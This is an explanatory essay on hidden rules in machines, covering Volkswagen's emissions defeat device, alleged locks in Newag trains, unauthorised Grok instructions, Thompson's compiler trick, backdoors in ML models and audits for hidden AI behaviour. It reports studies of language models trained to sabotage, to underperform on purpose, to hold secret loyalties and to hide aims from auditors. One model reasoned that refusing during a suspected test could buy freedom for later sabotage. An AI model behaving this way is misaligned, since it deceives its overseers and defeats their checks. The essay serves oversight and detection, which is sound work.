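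Winfield (2018) still supports safety rules, and insists that engineers must design every robot to minimise the likelihood of harm, as the makers of cash machines do. He doubts only whether the robot should weigh up the ethics of its actions for itself.

Leaving out anything that is easy to reverse helps more against intruders than against dishonest manufacturers. An intruder has to work with what is already in the machine, while a manufacturer can put in whatever it likes. Winfield writes that no technical step would reduce this risk, and that the main deterrent is the damage to a company's reputation if someone finds out. In *RoboCop*, nobody finds out about Directive 4 until RoboCop tries to arrest Jones.

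## Have builders hidden rules of their own in real machines?

In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in an American court to a fraud that depended on a hidden rule. Software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Researchers in Poland say they found hidden rules in passenger trains made by Newag, which denies putting them there. In 2025, the AI company xAI twice acknowledged that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without proper approval.

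### Volkswagen's two calibrations

The public rule in Volkswagen's case was a legal limit on nitrogen oxides, exhaust gases that contribute to smog and aggravate asthma. Before selling a new model in America, a manufacturer had to test it in a laboratory on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. The manufacturer reported the results to regulators, who repeated the tests on only some models. The law also banned "defeat devices", which weaken a car's pollution controls in normal driving.

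The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described Volkswagen's defeat device in a notice of violation in September 2015. The engine software read the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These readings make it easy to recognise a car being tested on rollers, because it speeds up and slows down on schedule while nobody turns the wheel. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the engine with one set of controls, or *calibration*. At other times it used a second calibration that let much more pollution through.

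On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that roughly 482,000 cars in the United States might be affected. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

In the notation of temporal logic, the public rule was roughly:

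always ( emissions ≤ limit )

Volkswagen's cars followed a weaker rule:

always ( car is on a test → emissions ≤ limit )

Directive 4 makes RoboCop break his public rules in a few rare cases, whereas Volkswagen's software followed the public limit on emissions only in the rare case that the official tests covered. An inspector who staged random arrests would probably miss Directive 4, but one who measured a Volkswagen's exhaust on an ordinary drive could find the excess emissions on the first trip.

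Researchers at West Virginia University did this in 2014, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that they found high emissions both in older Volkswagens and in newer ones with a different exhaust-cleaning system. A single faulty part was therefore unlikely to be the cause. Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical excuses, and recalled cars for a software update that did not fix the problem. It admitted to the second calibration in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation.

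When Volkswagen pleaded guilty, it agreed to a statement of facts that describes the motive. Around 2006, engineers working on a new diesel engine realised they could not meet the stricter American emissions limits and still make a car that enough people would buy. The hidden rule let the company sell the car anyway and advertise it as clean.

According to the same statement, parts of the exhaust system were failing in customers' cars, and by 2012 engineers suspected that the hidden rule was to blame. They thought some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained those parts. When they explained this to their supervisors, they were told to destroy the document describing the software. The engineers then made the software use the steering wheel's angle more, so that it could recognise a test more accurately. Volkswagen sent this change to existing customers, presenting it as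 an improvement to their cars.

The company paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, most of it for buying back or modifying cars. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, received 40 months in prison in 2017. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, received seven years. In May 2025, a German court convicted four other former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison.

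### Polish trains that would not start

In 2021, Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-western Poland, invited bids to service eleven of its Newag trains, which needed a major overhaul after a million kilometres. Newag, the manufacturer, lost the contract to SPS, an independent workshop that bid about $5.5 million, some $750,000 less. SPS followed Newag's 20,000 pages of instructions. When its mechanics had reassembled the first train, the onboard computer showed that the train was ready to run, but no voltage reached the motors. The second train had the same problem.

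BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) reports that Newag blamed a "safety system", which the instructions didn't mention. SPS was losing more than $1,000 a day in penalties, so someone there searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a group that had done well in computer security competitions. Three of its members copied the memory of several onboard computers and found that some stored values differed between trains that worked and trains that didn't. By changing those values, they got a train to start 48 minutes before managers arrived from the railway, which had been about to cancel the contract.

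The researchers then spent months reading the code to find out what had set those values. They reported several triggers, which varied from train to train:

- The train had spent at least ten days inside one of several areas, which the code defined by latitude and longitude.
- Someone had replaced a component, which the computer recognised by its serial number.
- The train had travelled a million kilometres.
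- The date had passed a certain point, after which the computer reported a compressor failure although the compressor worked.

The areas were rectangles around workshops that could service trains. One, a strip about 40 by 550 metres, lay on the premises of Newag's competitor PESA in Bydgoszcz. Another covered one of Newag's own workshops, but the code required an extra condition there, presumably so that someone could test the lock. The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of button presses that released a locked train. A software update removed this sequence after the press reported that SPS had got a train running.

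Whoever wrote these triggers presumably wanted trains to stop when a competitor serviced them. The code could not detect that directly, so it relied on indirect signs, which also stopped trains that were not being serviced. According to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, the earliest version counted how many days a train had stood idle. Two trains that were waiting for space at SPS locked up without ever going there, which undermined Newag's explanation that SPS had damaged the trains. A later version waited 21 days and also checked the train's location, but one batch of trains then switched off while passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, stranding their passengers.

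The date trigger contained a beginner's mistake. The code checked whether the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The programmer probably meant "on or after 21 November 2021", when the train was due for servicing. But 5 January 2022 fails the test, because 5 is less than 21 and 1 is less than 11. All three conditions are met only in the last ten days of November and the last eleven of December. The train went in for servicing early and came back in January 2022, so it ran normally until 21 November 2022, when it would not start and the mechanics could not find out why.

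### Newag's denial

Newag's 2025 position paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Are Polish railways safe?") states that the company never installed anything intended to break its trains or stop competitors from servicing them. Newag says that neither SPS nor the railway had a licence for the control software or ever asked for one, and that unauthorised tampering can itself cause strange faults. It also argues that it had no motive, since maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation.

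Newag's point about the licence may matter in court, but it doesn't explain why the coordinates of other companies' workshops were in the code. Newag's argument about motive is also weak. A small share of a large company's business can still be worth protecting, and Newag had just lost a contract worth millions. The locks also wouldn't have hurt its reputation much if everyone blamed the workshop. Michał Kowalczyk, one of the researchers, told iFixit that Newag had been charging about €25,000 to unlock a train.

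The researchers were working for SPS, which badly needed someone else to be at fault. That is a good reason to check their findings, but outsiders have only partly been able to do so. Still, the researchers found undocumented functions in 24 of the 29 trains they examined, which came from several operators. Janusz Cieszyński, a former Polish minister for digital affairs, also confirmed the findings, according to Rolling Stock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*.

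Newag at one point suggested that hackers had planted the code. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the company has since told a court that the Dragon Sector members did not modify the software. iFixit explains the legal reason for this. European law allows people to take software apart to fix faults, and Newag argues that people who changed nothing can't have fixed anything. The argument may help Newag's copyright claim, but it also makes those three researchers much harder to blame for the coordinates.

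No court has settled who wrote the code. Newag has sued the people who reported it. In Warsaw, it is claiming more than 6.4 million złoty from SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. In Gdańsk, it is claiming more than 5.1 million złoty for harm to its reputation and other complaints. Both cases were undecided in March 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026).

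Poland's competition authority opened an inquiry into Newag's market practices, although Newag says the authority had rejected a complaint from SPS in 2022. In March 2024, the country's anti-corruption bureau (CBA) began auditing a regional government's contract for 17 Newag trains, partly to look for technical measures of this kind, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*. The audit's opening does not prove that the trains contain hidden rules, which remain an allegation supported by strong technical evidence.

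### Two unannounced instructions in Grok

Grok is a chatbot, but it takes instructions in the same way as a language model that directs a robot. xAI adds a block of text to every conversation, and anyone at the company with access to that text can change how Grok behaves without retraining it. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, publicly promised that Grok would seek the truth above all.

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. The reasoning Grok displayed referred to an instruction to ignore any source that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

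Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee who thought the instruction would help had added it without asking anyone, and that the company had removed it. He also pointed out that xAI deliberately let users see Grok's instructions. There is no public evidence that Musk or Trump asked for the change. Jones added Directive 4 to protect himself, whereas Grok's instruction may have come from an employee trying to please his employer.

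In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person responsible. Many people suspected Musk because he had often posted about the same subject, but his posts don't show who made the change.

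xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It also promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Two months later, Grok's published instructions included a new line telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI deleted the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages, though the company blamed these mainly on other, outdated instructions it had mistakenly restored. In the same week, users noticed that the new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The published instructions didn't tell it to do this. xAI said that Grok, having no opinion of its own, had looked for its maker's. If that is right, there was no hidden rule behind the searches, but the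 effect for users was similar to that of one.

### How the real rules differ from Directive 4

| Rule | Trigger | Whom it served | How hidden it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 4 | An attempt to arrest a senior officer of OCP | Jones and his colleagues | Marked "Classified"; RoboCop couldn't read it |
| Volkswagen's calibration | Driving that didn't look like a test | The company | Concealed from buyers and regulators |
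| Locks in Newag's trains (alleged) | Idle time, place, date, distance or a new part | The company | Missing from the instructions |
| Grok, February 2025 | A source accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | Musk and Trump | Unannounced, but users could find it |
| Grok, May 2025 | Almost any question | Unclear | Unannounced |

Volkswagen's software is the clearest real counterpart of Directive 4, because the company installed it deliberately and lied about it for years. The train locks come closest to Jones's description of his rule, because they shut the trains down.

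Grok's February instruction resembles Directive 4 most in its content, since it exempted powerful people from a rule that applied to everyone else. xAI didn't announce the instruction, but it left the text where users could find it, so strictly speaking the rule wasn't hidden. Tesla's rolling stops weren't hidden either. Unlike RoboCop, who can't read Directive 4, a language model has to receive its instructions as text, and it may repeat them to a user who asks.

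When a hidden rule benefits only one person in a company, the rest of the company has a reason to remove it. xAI withdrew both of Grok's instructions soon after users noticed them, and OCP's chairman fires Jones as soon as he becomes a threat. But Volkswagen's rule earned money for the whole company, so supervisors who learned of it protected it. xAI's remedy was to require a second employee to approve each change, which would probably stop a programmer acting alone. It might have failed at Volkswagen, where the second employee could have been one of the supervisors who ordered the document destroyed.

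Another difference is that Jones's rule kept him out of prison, while Liang went to prison for writing software that protected Volkswagen's sales. An engineer ordered to write such software therefore has a selfish reason to refuse, if he expects someone to find out.

### What three cases can say about the rest

Nobody can work out how common hidden rules are from the exposed cases alone, because the number of exposed cases depends on both how often builders hide rules and how often they get caught. We would know of three hidden rules if builders had hidden four and outsiders exposed three-quarters of them, or if builders had hidden 300 and outsiders exposed one in a hundred.

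A better estimate requires someone to examine many machines, including those that nobody suspects. Dragon Sector found the locks in 24 of 29 trains, but many of those trains came to the researchers because they had broken down. The count is good evidence that the locks were widespread among trains with problems, and weaker evidence about the rest of Newag's fleet.

Diesel engines come closer, because regulators have looked at the whole industry more than once. In 1998, seven manufacturers of heavy truck engines settled EPA claims that software in about 1.3 million engines saved fuel on long motorway drives by letting out more nitrogen oxides. One of the seven, Cummins, agreed at the end of 2023 to pay $1.675 billion over similar allegations about pick-up trucks. But when the British government tested 37 diesel models after the Volkswagen scandal, it found no other manufacturer using software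 that recognised the test as Volkswagen's did. Most of the cars still polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, often because their makers had exploited loose wording in the rules.

These results suggest that hidden rules were fairly common among diesel manufacturers, but the results don't transfer easily to robots. Diesel manufacturers had a steady reason to cheat, because clean exhaust costs them something on every mile, and an easy trigger for the hidden rule, because the test was the same every time. A robot maker would be in a similar position if its safety tests followed a published script, but would find the trigger harder to write if the tests were varied and unannounced.

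Clumsy rules are also probably overrepresented among the known cases. Grok's instruction in May was discovered within hours because almost anything could trigger it. The Polish locks attracted suspicion because they stopped trains that had never been to a competitor's workshop. If the programmer had written the conditions correctly, the locks would have stopped only trains that a competitor had just taken apart, and Newag's claim that the mechanics had broken them would have been much easier to believe.

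## Can an outsider find out which rules a machine contains?

The Dragon Sector researchers started with a Polish train that would not move, so they knew something was wrong before they read any code. An outsider inspecting a machine that works normally has no such clue. How much the outsider can learn depends mostly on what the builder hands over. The builder may provide only the machine, or also its source code or, for a trained model, its internal numbers and training data.

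Finding a hidden rule is much harder than showing that a required one is missing. A required rule specifies when it applies. If the factory arm is supposed to stop for people, an inspector can put a dummy in its path, and if the arm hits the dummy even once, the rule is missing or doesn't work. To find a hidden rule, the inspector has to guess both when it applies and what it does.

Safe behaviour is weaker evidence of which rules a machine contains than unsafe behaviour. A robot arm that stops for a test dummy may have a working safety rule in its program, or it may be safe for some other reason. In the Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, protective circuits masked a software fault.

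### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the inspectors have only the machine, and test it in situations they choose at random. Let *p* be the chance that one test sets off the hidden rule. A single test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of setting it off at least once, the inspectors need:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of that fraction is about −3, and for small *p* the bottom is about −*p*, so:

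*n* ≈ 3/*p*

A trigger that comes up once in a million cases therefore takes about three million tests to find. At ten seconds each, the factory arm would need almost a year of nonstop testing. With 20 protected officers in a city of a million people, RoboCop's inspectors would have to stage about 150,000 arrests.

Six of Knight and Leveson's programs passed a million tests without a failure. By the same calculation, we can be 95% confident for any one of them that it fails in fewer than about three in a million cases of the same kind.

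A builder who wants to hide a rule can make *p* extremely small. If the trigger is a sequence of eight random letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and inspectors guessing at random would need more than 600 billion tests.

The calculation also assumes that the machine behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Volkswagen's software behaved differently in the laboratory, so *p* there was practically zero and no number of laboratory tests would have been enough.

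Inspectors can get round this by making their tests look like ordinary use. That is difficult with a language model, which can detect small signs that a situation is artificial. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe training versions of the model Claude to sabotage its maker, Anthropic. In one trial, a supposed employee pressed one of these models to release another AI system without authorisation. The model refused, after writing in its reasoning that this might be a test and that refusing might earn it more freedom for real sabotage later.

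### Why the source code may not be enough

An inspector who can read the source code doesn't have to wait for a trigger to come up. But the processor runs a *binary*, a long string of numbers that a program called a *compiler* produces from the source code.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used his Turing Award lecture to show what a dishonest compiler can do. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes a trick with four steps:

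1. He added some code to the compiler's source that looked for the Unix program that checks passwords. When the compiler translated that program, it would add a second password that Thompson knew.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this. So he added more code that looked for the source of the compiler itself and inserted both additions into the new binary.
3. He compiled this source once and installed the result as the official compiler.
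4. He deleted both additions from the source.

After that, the source code of the password program and the compiler was clean. But whenever someone used the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source, the new compiler contained both additions.

A compiler like this could also leave out the factory arm's distance check. The inspector would find the required rule in the source even though the arm's program didn't contain it. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code "that you did not totally create yourself", and warned that similar tricks at lower levels, such as the processor's instructions, would be even harder to detect. Criminals have since done something similar. wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016) lists two cases of viruses that worked through programming tools, one involving Delphi in 2009 and the other Apple's Xcode in 2015.

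Programmers have two main replies. The simpler one is a *reproducible build*, in which everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same binary. Programmers have to remove anything that varies, such as the date and time that many compilers write into their output. An outsider can then compile the published source and compare the result, byte by byte, with what is in the machine. This catches a builder who publishes one program and installs another, but it fails if everyone uses Thompson's compiler, because they will all get the same corrupted binary.

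David A. Wheeler addressed that problem in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Suppose an inspector has a suspect compiler, *B*, and the source code, *S*, that supposedly produced it. In the simplest case, *B* compiled itself from *S*. The inspector also needs a second compiler, *T*, from somewhere else.

1. The inspector compiles *S* with *T* and calls the result *X*. Its bytes differ from those of *B* because *T* translates in its own way, but *X* should behave exactly as *S* specifies.
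2. The inspector compiles *S* again, this time with *X*, and calls the result *Y*.
3. The inspector compares *Y* with *B*. If *B* really is a translation of *S*, they should be identical.

If *B* contains Thompson's additions, *Y* will not, because they are in neither *S* nor *T*, and the comparison will expose the difference. *T* can be a poor compiler, and can even contain other hidden code, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. Independence is easier to get here than it was for Knight and Leveson's students, who could make the same mistake by misunderstanding the same geometry. A secret password has to be added deliberately, so an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers to avoid detection.

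Both methods show only that the binary matches the source. Someone still has to read the source and notice, for example, that the arm's program counts people only if they wear a company badge. A missing rule is easier to find this way, since the inspector can follow every path in the program that leads to the motor and check that each passes through the brake. Builders often refuse to release their source, but Dragon Sector read the trains' binaries instead.

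### Backdoors in trained models

A trained model's rules are not written in source code that anyone could read. Inspectors may be able to get its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, but a large model has billions of them. Researchers call a hidden rule in such a model a *backdoor*.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical inspection. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well on the bank's tests. But the company can secretly sell customers advice on how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

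The proof has two parts, which differ in how much access the inspector has. If the inspector can only feed cases to the model, the company can add a backdoor to any model. The method uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Without the key, finding even one case where the altered model differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes that forging signatures is impractical, and much of the internet's security depends on the same assumption.

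In the other part, the inspector also has the weights and the training data. The company trains the model properly on honest data but secretly rigs the random numbers used in training. To tell the rigged model from a clean one, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard for any computer, though nobody has proved this. Goldwasser and colleagues showed this result only for two simple kinds of model, both far smaller than a language model.

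"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is right if it means that no efficient test can detect every backdoor a builder could plant. The backdoors people actually plant may be easier to detect.

Many attackers can't edit the weights and can only add misleading examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what they can hide. If a model can learn a trigger from labelled examples, so can an inspector who has the weights and as many examples of the same kind. A trigger planted this way therefore can't have the protection of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors.

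That should reassure a company worried about others tampering with its data more than a buyer who distrusts the company, because a dishonest builder can go beyond examples and rig the random numbers or set weights directly. Kaneko's theorem also assumes that the inspector has examples of the trigger, and getting them is usually the hard part.

Actual searches have had mixed results. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme that an American intelligence research agency began in 2019. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which was quick and worked best on small models. Others worked backwards from the model to find an input that would set off a backdoor, which was slower but arguably the most successful approach. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models, and the report describes large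 language models as an unsolved problem.

The teams also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model whose training images show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that as he would a deliberate backdoor. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't show that the builder was dishonest.

More recent methods do better on language models, at least on simple backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful response and none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the false alarm rate could still be about one in five. The scanner relies on models having memorised their triggers, so that some of them appear when a model writes freely. But in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only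 one of 512 free samples from a model with a backdoor was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a calculation on the weights alone, without running the models, to identify part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. In eight other models, trained with a penalty that interfered with the method, the trigger still ranked first at some points in the network but not overall, so a builder who knows how inspectors search can train a model to resist the search.

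Retraining a suspect model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues as showing that hidden behaviour could survive safety training, and that training a model against the behaviour could conceal it instead of removing it.

### Auditors who know something is there

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic held a contest to see whether auditors could find a language model's hidden aim. They trained the model to seek high marks from the programs that score its answers, and to hide this. Four teams with different kinds of access then searched for the aim without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. One method that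 did work used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to label.

A contest between human teams is hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess and had an AI agent investigate each one many times. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and it succeeded if any was right.

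| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, and a helper that made the model finish replies it had not begun | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and a helper that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and a helper that made the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

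One of the hidden behaviours resembles Directive 4. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. But when the helper had the model write the user's messages, it repeatedly produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the rule in 29 of 32 runs on the two versions with the weaker training against confession.

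Tools for examining the model's internals helped less than the best methods of questioning it. *AuditBench* attributes part of the problem to the agent, which often got useful evidence from a tool but didn't follow up on it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used a simpler test, in which an auditor made a single guess at a secret, and internal tools improved the results in most settings. The builder's training methods mattered at least as much as the tools. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

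Even 58% may be optimistic for a real inspection, because the agent knew that every model contained something hidden and so could never raise a false alarm about a clean one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include clean models. At the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests, and another team had to pick them out. The auditors classified only one model correctly, wrongly flagging all three clean models and missing one of the other two. When they were also allowed to train the models, they found the one they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin.

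Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both models that had been built to underperform. The training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so it worked less well for detection. A regulator who wants to prosecute the builder will care whether a model was built to underperform, though an owner who only wants a model that works may not.

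Lamerton and Roger tested a rule even closer to Jones's. They trained models to favour one politician in certain narrow circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors who didn't know which politician a model favoured never discovered the loyalty with any of five standard methods of questioning, even if they knew what triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, the best method exposed the loyalty 17% of the time. Checking the training data worked better. Another language model could pick out many of the suspicious examples, though less precisely when those examples made up a smaller share of the data. But builders rarely give outsiders their training data, and a dishonest builder could hand over a cleaned copy.

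The most successful audit had the easiest targets. The saboteur models in Treutlein and colleagues' study deleted files and disabled safety checks, and had not been trained to hide it. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly told three saboteurs from two innocent models within two hours. The auditor's summary identified only one of the saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but the researcher had to find it by reading the worst of about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher also worked for Anthropic, which made the models, and so had access that an outsider would need to request.

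### Checking the rules with a server

Even a thorough inspection is of little use if the builder changes the program afterward. Vanderelst and Winfield considered having each robot authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable the robot if the check failed. The robot could send a hash of its program, for example, and the server could compare it with the hash of the approved version. The minus sign that made their helpful robot aggressive would change the hash, so the altered robot would not run.

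They thought this was feasible but unlikely to deter "determined unethical designers, or hackers". They didn't list ways to defeat it, but some are easy to see. A dishonest builder can store a clean copy of the program in the robot and send the hash of that copy while the robot runs a different program. He can also delete the instruction that disables the robot.

An independent chip makes both of these harder. It can compute the hash of whatever the robot is about to run, sign the hash with a key the builder doesn't have, and cut power to the motors if the server rejects it. Many computers already contain chips that can do the first two.

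But no chip helps if the approved program already contains the hidden rule. Volkswagen could have registered its engine software with both calibrations in it, and every car would have passed the check. The server confirms only that the program is the approved one, so the check's value depends on how well someone inspected the program before approving it.

The check would still have helped with the Polish trains, because a register of approved versions would have kept a trace of the update that removed the undocumented way to unlock them. It also creates a new risk, because a robot that shuts down when it loses its connection might do so while carrying a patient.

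### Recording what the robot did

Some hidden rules will get past every inspection. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously store what the sensors detected and relevant data on the robot's internal state. A simple machine wouldn't need much storage. If the factory arm recorded 20 numbers a hundred times a second, at eight bytes each, it would produce about 1.4 gigabytes a day, though video would take far more.

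A recording can show that a required rule was missing or failed. If the scanner reported a person at 1.4 metres and the program sent no command to brake, the fault lies in the program. Investigators of the Tempe crash used the car's records to discover Uber's one-second delay.

The robot's record can also help distinguish a mistake from a hidden rule. Suppose Vanderelst and Winfield's robot points to the wrong button and its user loses. If the robot was misinformed about which button was correct, its record will show that it predicted she would win. If it was the aggressive version, the record will show that it predicted she would lose, along with the reversed score that made it choose that outcome. The record won't show whether somebody typed the minus sign on purpose.

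Investigators can feed the recorded inputs back into a copy of a trained model and change them. This works even when the trigger is rare, because the investigators start from a case in which it was present. If the record contains 1,000 details and one of them is the trigger, they can remove half the details, see whether the behaviour persists, and keep halving. That takes about ten replays instead of millions of random tests, though a trigger that combines several details would take longer to find.

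A large fleet would also produce recordings quickly. Ten thousand robots that each make 100 decisions a day make three million decisions in three days, and a rule designed to switch off during tests should stay active in ordinary use. But recordings can reveal the rule only after it has taken effect, and by then somebody may have been hurt.

A dishonest builder could also make the recorder leave things out. It is safer if another company supplies the recorder and connects it directly to the sensors and motors, so that the robot's program can't filter the data. Investigators would then have a reliable record of the robot's actions, but they would still depend on the builder's software for the predictions and scores behind them.

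## Who can make builders install a safety rule and keep it?

A recorder from another company helps only if the robot carries it, and a builder with something to hide won't volunteer to fit one, so somebody else has to make the builder do it. Asimov's laws can't do this because they give orders to robots rather than to builders. Murphy and Woods pointed out in 2009 that a robot is legally a product, so after an injury people look for whoever built it, instructed it wrongly or failed to stop it.

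### Laws for the people who make robots

Murphy and Woods rewrote the Three Laws. Their First Law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics". In practice, this means a written safety plan, checklists, a recorder, and a robot that stops or returns home when it loses its signal. They suggested that developers imagine what a group of experts would write about the robot after an accident.

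Murphy and Woods wrote that some research groups among their own colleagues would rather ask for forgiveness than permission. In 1995, for example, a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to cross the United States in a self-driving car without getting all the necessary permits, and had to stop in Kansas.

Their Second Law requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. A hospital robot might obey a nurse, refer a visitor's order to her, and ignore a hacker. Their Third Law lets a robot protect itself if it can also hand over control smoothly. Uber's test car handed over control badly, sounding its alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact.

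Two British research councils brought together a group in September 2010 that also wrote rules for people. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, set out the five rules:

- Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- People are responsible for what robots do, and should design and operate them to comply with the law, including the law on privacy.
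- Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
- Nobody should design a robot to deceive vulnerable users, and its machine nature should be plain.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The rule against deception comes closest to a ban on hidden rules. Boden and colleagues suggest that anyone who deals with a robot should be able to find out what it is, and perhaps what its manufacturer really made it to do. They raise the possibility of a public database listing each robot's functions. For the last rule, they prefer to treat robots like cars, which have a registered keeper in Britain, rather than like dogs, which had none. An injured person would then at least know whom to approach first.

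In its commentary, the group called it unlikely that anyone would "deliberately set out to build a robot which breaks the law", but Volkswagen was at the time selling cars designed to do so. Alan Winfield was one of the group's fourteen authors, and a few years later his laboratory showed that a small change could make a helpful robot act against its user.

Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, objects that the rule on safety is redundant because consumer law has long required products to be safe, and she is right about the law. The British rules are also deliberately non-binding, so they can remind an honest designer of a duty but give nobody the power to make a dishonest one comply.

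### Who checks a robot in Europe

The main law for robots like the factory arm will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. On 20 January 2027, it will replace an older directive. The AI Act, the new Product Liability Directive, and ISO 10218 (an international standard for industrial robots) also matter.

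| Instrument | Who checks | What they check | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Usually the maker; an outside body for some learning systems; national authorities | Design, risks and documents | Before sale, and later if an authority suspects a danger | Recall, a sales ban, and penalties that vary by country |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | The maker or an outside body; national authorities | Data, records, accuracy and human oversight | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
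| Product Liability Directive | A court | Whether a defect caused the harm | After an injury | Compensation |
| ISO 10218:2025 | The maker, or a tester it pays | Design and installation | Usually before use | None of its own |

Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker must assess the robot's risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker must remove each hazard by design if possible, guard against those that remain, and use warnings only for the risks that are left. A "keep clear" sticker can't replace a force limit that the maker could have fitted. The maker must also sign a declaration that the robot complies and keep the technical file for at least ten years.

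For most machines, nobody but the maker looks at the file before the sale. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A robot that has learned to detect people may need an outside examination, while one with a force limit in ordinary code can go on sale on its maker's own assessment. This is a sensible use of scarce examiners if makers are honest, since ordinary code is easier to get right, but a dishonest maker can switch off a limit with one line of ordinary code.

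The word "self-evolving" is also ambiguous. A maker could claim that a controller no longer evolves if it stopped learning before it left the factory.

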